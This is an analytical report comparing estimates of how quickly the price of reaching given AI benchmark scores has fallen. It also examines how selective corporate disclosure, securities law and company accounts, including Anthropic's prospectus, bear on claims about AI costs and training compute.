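From the first row to the last, the price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. Epoch AI reports 40-fold a year because it fits a straight line through the logarithms of all six prices, and that line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. The end date matters even more. The same first-to-last calculation in May 2024 would have given about 130-fold a year, but the price fell only 8% in the next seven months.

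Across all the benchmarks and score levels, Epoch AI found that the price of matching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The evidence for the top of that range is thin. The 900-fold figure is for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, and it comes from a trend line through four models released over seven months. The lowest price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in that time, so the 900-fold figure extrapolates the trend to a full year rather than describing an observed fall. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. The slowest decline was for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, where the price fell about 9-fold a year over 19 months.

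The price of "GPT-4 quality" also depends on the test. At the end of May 2024, the cheapest model to match GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond cost $0.13 per million tokens, while the cheapest to match it on MMLU cost $2.19. On HumanEval, a programming test, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4 by 71% to 67% in June 2023, at less than a tenth of the price. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 68% on MMLU, against 86% for GPT-4, so it was a poor substitute for most purposes.

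The estimated rate of decline can also depend heavily on how the trend line is fitted. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* measured how quickly the cost of a given score on Aider Polyglot, another programming test, was halving. Fitting cost against date gave a halving time of 2.43 months, while fitting date against cost gave 1.03 months. The same data therefore imply that costs fell about 31-fold or about 3,200-fold a year, depending on the fit. The two fits nearly agree when points lie close to a line, so a gap this wide means the points are badly scattered.

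Epoch AI's 2025 figures are for price per token, so they don't reflect changes in how many tokens a model uses. Gundlach and colleagues instead calculated the price of running a whole benchmark from April 2024 to November 2025, multiplying each model's token counts by its token prices. They then regressed the log of that price on score and date. Their main sample keeps only the best-value models, leaving out any that an earlier model beat on both score and price, so the result is closer to a threshold study than to the hedonic regression it resembles.

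Their rate of 5 to 10 times a year is well below most of Epoch AI's figures. They attribute the gap partly to counting tokens and partly to starting later, after the steep falls that followed GPT-4's launch. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Adding the models that weren't good value nearly halved the falls.

Gundlach and colleagues found, as Epoch AI did, that prices fell unevenly. Prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year for those in the lowest. In the band from 40% to 60%, prices for closed models dropped suddenly, with no matching drop for open-weight models. Gundlach and colleagues suspect competition caused this, since a technical advance would probably have lowered both.

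The study's factor of about 3 a year for algorithms comes from dividing the price trend for open-weight models by the trend in hardware prices. For example, if open-weight prices fell fourfold in a year while hardware became a third more productive per dollar, algorithms would account for the remaining factor of 3. The study is the only one of these that tries to estimate a term of the compute identity, but its estimate includes any error in the hardware trend and any change in the hosts' margins.

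By contrast, the price of running the leading models on the benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and generated more reasoning.

### Thirteen times a year

In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) went further in counting tokens. For each benchmark score, they looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit that reached it. Their five benchmarks were OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath (both mathematics), GPQA Diamond, chess puzzles and puzzles based on unfamiliar games. On average, the price of reaching a given score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year.

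The rate at which AI became cheaper differed less between benchmarks than in the 2025 study. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that it became 16 to 19 times cheaper a year for mathematics and 7 to 10 times cheaper for the games. They also say that the overall fall is four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, measured in log rates. DNA sequencing became 1.84 times cheaper each year, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese summary of the research.

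Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with an example in which the price fell much faster than average. OpenAI's o3, which they date to 31 January 2025, scored 75% on GPQA Diamond after correcting for guessing (81% of its answers were right), at about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year.

At Luna's current output price, $0.0004 buys about 330 tokens, so Luna must have answered with almost no written working. Much of the saving therefore came from using fewer tokens. The calculation probably also includes OpenAI's 80% price cut of 30 July 2026, because that date fits "just under 18 months" and $0.0004 would have bought fewer than 70 tokens at the launch price. Without the cut, the fall would be about 145-fold. The cut lowered the price by a factor of 5, part of which could be a lower markup,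 and careful token counting can't correct for that.

The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell fastest just after a model first reached it. The price fell by an average of 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge a premium until rivals catch up. Pplware notes that the study doesn't test this explanation, and that the slowdown appeared on three of the five benchmarks.

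This pattern matters for forecasting when a new capability will become affordable. If prices keep falling 75-fold a year for two years, the total fall is about 5,600-fold. If the log rate instead slows steadily from the first figure to the second, the total is about 350-fold. The average of 13 also hides this pattern because it mixes scores that models have just reached with scores that became routine long ago.

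Prices also fall unevenly over time, which averages don't show. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, FrontierMath costs barely improved between 2025 and 2026, then collapsed in mid-2026. A rate calculated in early 2026 would have missed the collapse, and one calculated a few months later would have made it look like a trend.

In August 2026, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* used Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task to estimate a fall of about 30-fold over the previous year. These threshold studies disagree by large factors, but most support Altman's rule of a tenfold fall each year as a rough description of the lowest price of reaching a fixed score. They don't show that the rule holds for a provider's average unit cost or the price of a typical model.

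### The whole market

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) studied how prices changed across the whole price list, including models that buyers looking for the lowest price would ignore. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Most came from archived web pages, whose underlying data often included prices that the visible page didn't show. The data cover text and code models sold to software developers, and input prices again count three times as much as output prices.

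The next step was to turn 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability number for each of 782 models. No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu borrowed a method that educational researchers use to compare pupils who sat different exams:

logit(score) = a × (capability − d) + error

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which is 0 for a score of 50% and about 2.2 for 90%. Each benchmark has a difficulty d and a value a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu estimated these values and the models' capabilities by finding the combination that best fits all the scores together. Ten benchmarks on which both older and newer models were tested, which Zhu calls anchors, put the generations on a common scale. Zhu fitted the anchors first and then added the other benchmarks to that scale.

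Only 500 models had both a capability score and usable prices, and the main results use 496 of them. Zhu ran the hedonic regression on overlapping 13-month windows, each starting one month after the last, and linked the latest monthly change from each window into an index. This method lets the price premium for capability change over time, and in one version of the calculation the premium halved.

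From January 2025 to July 2026, matched-model methods showed AI prices falling by 7% a year (0.07 in log terms), while the hedonic index showed them falling by 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7 (0.51 in log terms). The hedonic estimate's 95% interval runs from a factor of 1.1 to 2.4 a year (0.11 to 0.89 in log terms). Matched models therefore missed about 86% of the log decline. This matters beyond AI forecasting because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in its consumer price index. Economists had already encountered the same problem with microprocessors.

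The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logs. As in the imaginary market, the quality-adjusted decline came entirely from better models entering at similar prices. Average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations, which is worth 0.58 a year in the regression. Subtracting this from the 0.07 rise gives the fall of 0.51.

Half of the decline happened in two months, February and September 2025. New models caused most of the drop in those months, above all DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini in February and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini in September. Models already on sale hardly changed in price in either month.

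From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. Starting the calculation one month later, in February 2025, removes one of the two big steps and lowers the yearly rate from 0.51 to 0.43. Zhu warns against using a rate from such a short and uneven period to forecast later months, and the flat months of 2026 support the warning.

Zhu also found and corrected an error in the index caused by a change of data source. The first version of the paper ran to August 2026 and gave a rate of 0.73. August was the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones, and almost every listing in the data changed with the source. The median price change was zero among the 203 models with a price in both July and August, so the extra fall came from the change of source. Zhu moved the end date after seeing the August result, which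 researchers normally try to avoid, but published both rates and explained the decision.

An older OECD index gives a similar rate. According to Zhu, it fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025 after adjusting for quality, or 0.88 a year in logs (a factor of 2.4 per year). The index covers an earlier period and includes kinds of AI beyond text and code, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

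### Why 1.7 and 13 can both be right

Zhu's factor of 1.7 and Emberson and Roodman's 13 differ mainly because they describe different models. Zhu averages over the benchmarked models on sale, including outdated ones that sellers still list. Emberson and Roodman assume a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Pplware reports their caveat that real users don't do this and so save less.

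But the choice of models can't explain the whole gap, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability. The lowest price per token fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year (0.46 in logs) when that level was the January 2025 median. It fell by a factor of 2.3 (0.84 in logs) when the level was the 75th percentile, though that estimate ranged from 0.22 to 1.45 in logs depending on the errors in the capability scores.

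Part of the remaining gap arises because Zhu's figures are per token, so they would miss the saving when a newer model answers a question with a few hundred tokens instead of thousands. The studies also track different performance levels. By definition, half of the benchmarked models on sale in January 2025 had already reached the median, so the steep early fall in the price of that performance was probably over. Gundlach and colleagues' 1.7-fold rate for the lowest-scoring models fits this explanation. Finally, the studies cover different periods, and Zhu's ends in the month that OpenAI cut the price of Luna, most likely too early to include the cut.

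Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish a decline. In natural-log units, one version of that index fell by 0.48 a year and the other two rose by 0.31 and 0.79, and all three intervals include zero. The interval for the falling version runs from a fall of 1.45 to a rise of 0.62, so it is consistent with anything from a roughly fourfold yearly fall in price to a near doubling.

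The token counts are the main weakness. Artificial Analysis measured how many tokens each model needs once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied those counts to every earlier month. If a model had started using fewer tokens during 2025, the index would not reflect the change. About two-thirds of the observations date from before the measurement. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in Emberson and Roodman's work over the same period. Zhu therefore says that these series cannot test the 13-fold decline, and has withdrawn a per-task result from the paper's first version.

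A small sample suggests that buyers gain more than Zhu's main index shows. That index counts every model equally, however few people use it. For 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter in 2025, a simpler hedonic index fell by a factor of 7 a year (1.94 in logs) when models counted equally, and by a factor of about 22 (3.07 in logs) when Zhu weighted them by how many tokens customers sent them. OpenRouter makes switching easy, so its customers are probably more price-conscious than most, and the weighted rate may not apply to a large company with a contract and a preferred supplier.

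A forecaster estimating when a particular task will become affordable should start from the threshold studies, because a buyer with a well-defined task can look for the cheapest model that does it. The hedonic rate is better suited to questions about average prices, such as how much more AI the same industry spending buys this year. Using 13 to answer those questions would greatly exaggerate the gain, unless buyers everywhere switched to cheaper models as readily as the threshold method assumes.

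### How independent the evidence is

These researchers don't work for the companies that set the prices, and several publish their data or code. But all of them use list prices, so changes in markups and discounts can distort their results. Zhu checked 40 prices by hand and found no errors, although none of the 40 came from the archived pages that supply most of the data. The figures are probably an accurate record of what companies posted.

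A single company's pricing decision can also move Zhu's index. GPT-5 nano accounts for 43% of the index's fall in September 2025, and so for roughly an eighth of its total decline over 18 months. If OpenAI was selling the model at a loss, that part of the decline reflects a subsidy rather than progress.

The companies also supply some of the evidence on quality. In Zhu's data, developers reported 26% of the benchmark scores, Epoch AI ran 23% itself, independent leaderboards supplied 34%, and the rest have no clear source. The developers' share is 40% on the ten anchor benchmarks, which are used to compare one generation of models with the next on the scale, and 19% on the others.

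Even an honestly reported score can mislead if the developer's training text included the test questions or close copies of them. This is benchmark contamination, the problem Appenzeller warned about. It can lift a cheap model over a threshold that it would otherwise have missed, which makes prices seem to fall faster than they really do. Tom's Hardware reports that some of the benchmarks Emberson and Roodman used include random elements to prevent this, and that prices fell faster on the ones without them. Contamination would produce that result, but so would a real difference in how quickly AI improved at different kinds of task.

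Zhu tested for contamination by checking whether models from different years with equal overall capability score alike on each anchor benchmark. If many later models do unexpectedly well on an old benchmark, it no longer measures the same thing for both generations. Nine anchors had enough data for the test, and six failed it. This suggests contamination but doesn't prove it, because models from different years differ in more than their training data. A more direct test would compare models from before and after a benchmark's publication, but this was impossible for seven of the ten anchors because nearly every model came after publication.

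GPQA Diamond and MMLU are both among the six. Epoch AI used both in 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, as did Emberson and Roodman. These studies therefore share a possible source of error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The last two studies also both used OTIS Mock AIME, which passed the test.

Removing the six suspect benchmarks hardly changed which models Zhu's scale ranks above which. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.998, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The measured rate of decline changed much more, by an amount that depends on how the calculation handles uncertainty about each model's capability. Zhu compared three treatments:

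| Treatment of uncertain capability | Log fall a year, all ten anchors | Log fall a year, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (main result) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Point estimates | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

For the plausible-values method, Zhu ran the calculation 20 times, each time drawing every model's capability at random from the range its scores allow. This random variation weakens the measured link between capability and price, so the method gives the slowest price decline. The point-estimate method treats each model's most likely capability as exact. Regression calibration pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered the data in the same month. Zhu doesn't know which method is right for these data.

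Removing the six benchmarks lowers the rates because a hedonic index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. Without those benchmarks, the average model improved by about as much as before, but price rose only about half as steeply with capability under calibration and point estimates, so each unit of improvement counted for about half as much. In the imaginary market, halving β from 0.42 to 0.21 would reduce the price decline from 19% to 10% without changing the models' ranking.

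The drop from 0.51 to 0.34 is small enough to be chance under plausible values, but it is clearly established under the other two treatments. Even when several capability scales rank models in nearly the same order, a forecaster can't safely assume that any of them will do for a price index.

All six estimates are still at least 4.7 times the matched-model rate, which is fairly good evidence that following the same models from month to month understates progress. However, with the suspect benchmarks removed, only one of the three intervals excludes a rate of zero.

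The table gives each result as an annual factor, so 1 means no change.

| Study | Quantity | Period | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Lowest price per token for a fixed score | Varies by score, 2021 to 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running a benchmark at a given score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same for open-weight models, after removing hardware gains | April 2024 to November 2025 | about 3 |
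| Emberson and Roodman | Lowest price per question for a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | about 13 |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a given capability | Year to August 2026 | about 30 |
| OECD | Quality-adjusted price across several kinds of AI | March 2023 to January 2025 | 2.4 |
| Zhu, matched models | List price per token of the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |
| Zhu, hedonic, main result | List price per token at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) |
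| Zhu, hedonic, all six estimates | List price per token at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Zhu, cheapest models | Lowest price per token above a fixed capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Zhu, per task | Price per completed task at constant capability | Varies, April 2025 to July 2026 | no decline established |

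## Which figures companies choose to publish

Most independent studies of AI prices start from price lists, which companies have to post if they want customers, but companies don't have to publish their unit costs. Alphabet decides before each earnings call whether to give a figure for the cost of serving Gemini, and for which product and period, so forecasters see only the figures it chose. This selection can bias an estimated trend even if every published number is correct.

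Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) make the classic economic argument that a company can't gain by withholding information. Both assume that the company knows the truth, can't lie about it and pays nothing to publish it, and that its audience knows all this.

Suppose providers' unit costs fell by anything from 0% to 80% last year, with every value equally likely. If no provider publishes its figure, investors assume 40% for everyone. A provider whose costs fell 60% benefits from publishing, as does any provider above 40%. The providers that haven't published now average 20%, so those above 20% publish too, then those above 10%, and so on. In the end, only a provider whose costs didn't fall has no reason to publish, and investors take silence to mean 0%.

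AI companies don't behave like this. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) offers one explanation, which is that publishing can harm a company, for instance by helping its competitors. Suppose the harm to a provider is equivalent to a 10-point drop in the figure investors believe. Providers below 20% then stay silent. Investors assume a silent provider is at 10%, the average for that group, so a provider at exactly 20% would gain 10 points by publishing, just enough to offset the harm. If the harm is equivalent to 30 points, every provider below 60% stays silent. The published figures then average 70%, although the average improvement across all providers is only 40%.

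Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) explains that companies may stay silent even if publishing is free, because investors may not know whether they have the information. If half the providers never measured their costs, one with a poor result can pass for one with no result. In the example, providers that measured a fall of less than about 33% stay silent. The average fall among all silent providers, including those that never measured, is 33%, so publishing a smaller figure would only hurt a provider.

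In these models, investors aren't misled on average, because they lower their valuations of companies that don't disclose figures. A forecaster who simply averages the published figures makes no such correction.

### Why AI companies stay silent

Two AI companies have acknowledged that publishing information can help competitors, as Verrecchia described. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published internal measurements and conceded that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". That month, Anthropic chose not to publish much of its own data. It had let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.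 Anthropic said it was withholding information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions as protecting commercial secrets and safety, and accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. METR had concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which many investors would consider good news. A company may therefore withhold a figure because it is too good to share with rivals, so silence about a unit cost is weak evidence that the cost is high.

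Dye's problem came up when Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 without results for the quarter that had ended 26 days earlier. Some people accused the company of hiding a bad quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it couldn't have prepared the figures to the required standard in time. The company added them a week later, and they were weaker. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that it had returned to an operating loss. The weaker results don't show whether the accountants had finished the figures by 26 October.

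Research on other industries also finds selective disclosure. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of 401 financial executives, nearly three in five of whom agreed that the risk of giving away company secrets was an important barrier to voluntary disclosure. *Is Silence Golden?* (Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, 2011) found that companies that stopped issuing earnings guidance had been performing worse than those that continued.

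Companies also choose what to compare their results with. If a company made $110 million last year, including $10 million from selling a building, a profit of $105 million this year looks like a fall. If the company mentions the sale, the same profit looks like a 5% rise from $100 million. Schrand and Walther (2000), in *Strategic Benchmarks in Earnings Announcements*, found that managers were more likely to mention a gain of this kind from the previous year than a loss. Mentioning a loss would have made the previous year look better and the current year look worse by comparison.

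The best performers don't always advertise their standing. *Strategic Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2015) examined which rankings 240 MBA programmes displayed on their websites and found that mid-ranked schools were the most likely to display theirs and top schools the least likely. A provider well known for its cost advantage might likewise see little need to publish it.

Audiences make selective publication easier by being too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes laboratory games in which players with unfavourable information tended to withhold it, and many of the other players were not suspicious enough of the silence. None of this research measured AI costs, so forecasters can't use it to estimate how large the bias is for AI.

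### The best of five

Suppose a company has five AI products whose costs fall by different amounts each year. The declines in the natural log of cost are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 1.0 (a factor of 2.7) and a standard deviation of 0.5. At the end of the year, the company announces the largest decline.

The largest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. So the expected announcement is:

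1.0 + 1.163 × 0.5 = 1.58

That is a factor of 4.9. The company has measured the product correctly and reported it honestly, yet its typical product improved only 2.7 times. With more products to choose from, the gap grows:

| Products to choose from | Expected log fall of the best | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.77 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 1.93 | 6.9 |

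Most of the damage comes with very little choice. A company with only two products already reports 3.6 instead of 2.7.

The effect also depends on how much the products differ. If all five run on the same new chips, they share part of each year's gain, and choosing among them doesn't change that part. When half of the variance is shared, the expected announcement is a factor of 4.1. Halving the standard deviation to 0.25 instead reduces it to 3.6.

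If the differences between products are mostly luck, the product with this year's highest factor will probably reach only 2.7 next year. A company that had to report on the same product again would have to announce that lower figure. One that can switch to the new top product will announce about 4.9 every year, so its series will look steady. Alphabet changes units from call to call, which would allow this kind of switching, though nothing shows that it picks its units this way. A forecaster who assumes a factor of 4.9 a year for five years when the true factor is 2.7 will overestimate the total change by a factor of about 18.

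A company with one product can produce a similar bias by choosing when to publish. If it publishes only in years when the log fall is above 1.0, it publishes half the time, and the falls it reports average 1.40, a factor of about 4.

Short measurement periods give a company more figures to choose from. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measurements the company had designed, including one of how it divides its computing between uses. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic found that 6% of its research and development computing went to safety work, based on the week of 13 to 20 July. If Anthropic picked the week in advance, the figure is noisy but fair. If it had measured every week for a year and published the highest figure,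 that figure would typically be more than two standard deviations above the weekly average. Anthropic did give the dates, so readers can ask for figures from other weeks.

### What the law can punish

An American company can't safely invent a cost figure, because investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The rule covers false statements that would matter to a reasonable investor, including those made on earnings calls, and true statements that mislead because of what they leave out. Investors have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or misleading, or was reckless about it. Pichai's 78% is therefore very likely to be true of some unit that Alphabet measures.

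The law restricts companies much less in choosing which true figures to publish. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that bans misleading statements. If Alphabet had said nothing about Gemini's costs in February 2026, an investor couldn't have sued under that provision for the silence alone. It is also hard to prove that a percentage is a half-truth when nobody has defined the unit.

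In January 2020 the SEC issued guidance on key performance metrics that addresses this problem. A company that uses a metric should consider defining it and explaining how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors and how managers use it. If the company changes the method, it should consider disclosing the change, the reasons for it and the effect, and may need to recalculate earlier figures. Alphabet's cost claims would be far more useful with these details.

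But the guidance interprets the rules for the written discussion of results in a company's filings, and Pichai made his remarks on a call. The guidance applies only to material information, meaning information important to investors, and a company of Alphabet's size can argue that the cost of serving one product isn't material. It also lets the company choose which metric to report.

US courts usually dismiss suits over vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, so OpenAI's phrase "dramatically reduced" carries less legal risk than a specific percentage would. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 also protects forecasts by listed companies if the company identifies them as forecasts and adds meaningful warnings. Nvidia's February 2026 claim about how few chips Rubin would need for training was partly a forecast of this kind. Forecasters should therefore give a company's measured,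 numerical results more weight than its promises.

A prospectus is stronger evidence than either. Investors who buy shares in an initial public offering can sue the company over a material false statement in the registration document without proving that anyone meant to deceive them, and the legal protection for forecasts doesn't apply. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes how Anthropic's prospectus listed a delay of more than a month in training a new model as a business risk. After the shares began trading, its chief executive presented a delay of at least six weeks as safety leadership. The blog scorns that presentation but accepts that some delay happened, because lying about it in a prospectus would be risky. It adds that no outsider ever saw the original schedule.

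### What Alphabet's accounts can confirm

Company accounts are good evidence of total spending, such as Alphabet's $51.4 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. But to check a unit cost, an outsider needs both the total cost of serving and the number of units served.

The 78% may not be a cost per token, but suppose the units are tokens that Google's business customers use. On the two figures Tunguz compared, their number grew about 52-fold between December 2024 and the end of 2025. If the cost of each had fallen 78%, the total bill would have grown by:

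52 × 0.22 = 11.4

Alphabet's depreciation rose by about $5.8 billion in 2025, to $21.1 billion. If, for simplicity, all of that increase came from serving these tokens, a 78% fall in unit cost would mean that the cost of serving them rose 11.4-fold, from $0.56 billion to $6.4 billion. With no fall in unit cost, it would have risen 52-fold, from $0.11 billion to $5.9 billion. Both results are consistent with the published total, so Alphabet's accounts don't show whether unit cost fell by 78% or not at all.

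Cost of revenue, which is what a company spends to deliver its products, doesn't solve the problem in 2026 either. Alphabet's figure includes data centre costs, but also payments to YouTube creators and to phone makers that send it searches. Costs also don't closely track the year's engineering, because servers that Alphabet started using in the third quarter of 2026 will still be adding depreciation in 2032.

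### Anthropic's prospectus

AI developers have begun to publish accounts in which computing is the main expense, so their computing costs are much easier to see than Alphabet's. Before its October 2026 filing, Anthropic had disclosed its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year) but little else about its finances. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* noted that no public document yet contained audited figures for growth and margins. In May Anthropic had put its run-rate at $47 billion. Its revenue for the April to June quarter was $11.56 billion, or $46 billion a year, so the earlier figure was close.

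The filing also gives the total cost of computing, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes as chips, data centres and power for both training and serving:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | $9.86 billion |
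| Revenue per dollar of computing | $0.50 | $1.82 | $1.72 |

By quarter, the ratio in the bottom row rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That is about 3.7 times a year, close enough to the efficiency rates in this field to be mistaken for one. The ratio would have risen even if no chip or algorithm had improved, because Anthropic had ordered its computing 12 to 18 months ahead and its bill didn't move with demand during the period. New customers therefore added revenue without raising the bill.

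Sacra, an investment research site, calculated that it then fell by 17% in one quarter. The drop came from Anthropic buying $5 billion of short-term computing, which the company said cost significantly more than capacity under long contracts, and not from chips becoming worse.

The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports the company's explanation that the figures reflected more revenue per dollar of computing. That was true compared with a year earlier, when each dollar of computing brought in about $0.68 of revenue, but not compared with the previous quarter. Because the company had filed its revenue and computing totals for each period, readers could work out the less flattering quarterly comparison.

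The filing's closest figure to unit cost is cost of revenue, which covers running Claude for paying customers. It was $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025 and $2.38 billion a year later. As a share of revenue, it fell from 88 cents per dollar to 15, so the average markup (revenue divided by cost) rose from 1.1 to 6.8. If Anthropic's prices and mix of products had stayed the same, its unit cost would have fallen by 83%. If customers moved to more expensive models, unit cost fell by less.

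The average price per million tokens would settle much of this. In September 2026, 22V Research (2026) wrote that most investors wanted the filing to include it. If that price were $3, the cost of serving a million tokens would be about 44 cents, and the same calculation for 2025 would give a trend. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* lists measures such as large customers, customer retention and revenue per employee, which matter to shareholders but do not help with this calculation.

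Even cost of revenue depends on a company's decisions. Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the bill between serving and research. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. If a tenth of that actually went to serving, the cost of serving would be 25% higher. Anthropic also excludes the cost of free users from cost of revenue.

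Anthropic has also made a claim about its markup, which is rare. It said that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, "while preserving our margins". If the margin on each task stayed the same, Anthropic's own cost per task also fell by about 40%. Forecasters can use that figure as a rough estimate for this one change of model. The estimate would be more reliable if Anthropic had defined the margin, because the average across all its products could hold steady while the margin on Opus shrank.

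Suppliers sometimes disclose figures that their customers haven't published. Hill reported that SpaceX's prospectus disclosed that Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. Because Anthropic didn't choose to publish that figure, it is less subject to selective disclosure by Anthropic, but it is a monthly payment rather than a cost per operation.

OpenAI's costs became public through the press. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, summarises OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. That cost therefore depends largely on what Microsoft charges, and a better contract could lower it without any change in the chips.

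### How much computing Anthropic uses for training

No outsider can measure how many operations a private training run used. Epoch AI uses the developer's figure when there is one. Otherwise it counts the operations from the model's design and training data, or estimates them from the chips used and how long they ran. It prefers counting when possible, because hardware estimates usually need more assumptions. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish either set of details.

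Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so errors in estimating parameters and text multiply. An outsider who guesses twice the true number of parameters and twice the true amount of text will overestimate the total number of operations by a factor of four.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that outside estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took far fewer. The company had made a similar correction in March 2025, when, according to Willison (2025), it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10<sup>26</sup> model and had cost a few tens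 of millions of dollars to train.

The prospectus gives only a very loose check on Kaplan's statement. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, $5.93 billion would buy about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, enough for about 40 training runs of 10<sup>26</sup>. Anthropic could clearly have afforded much larger models. Its research budget is consistent with Kaplan's statement but does not show that the statement is true.

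This is still the best evidence available, and it deserves more weight than an outside guess because Anthropic has the records and the claim is in operations, a unit that doesn't change. Selection could still affect it, since "most" leaves out an unknown number of larger models, perhaps including those of greatest interest to forecasters. The figure for a released model may also leave out failed runs and experiments, as DeepSeek's $5.6 million did, or the computing a larger model used to produce its training text. Being below 10<sup>26</sup> operations is also convenient, because California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses that threshold to decide which models count as frontier models.

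How much the correction changes a forecast depends on when the errors arose. If outsiders had always overestimated training compute by a factor of three, their growth rate would still be right. If their estimates were right in 2023 but three times too high in 2026, they would have overstated growth in training compute by a factor of 1.44 a year. They would also have understated algorithmic progress by the same factor, because the correction doesn't change the models' capabilities. An actual figure for each model would let forecasters tell these cases apart.

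### OpenAI's pretraining losses

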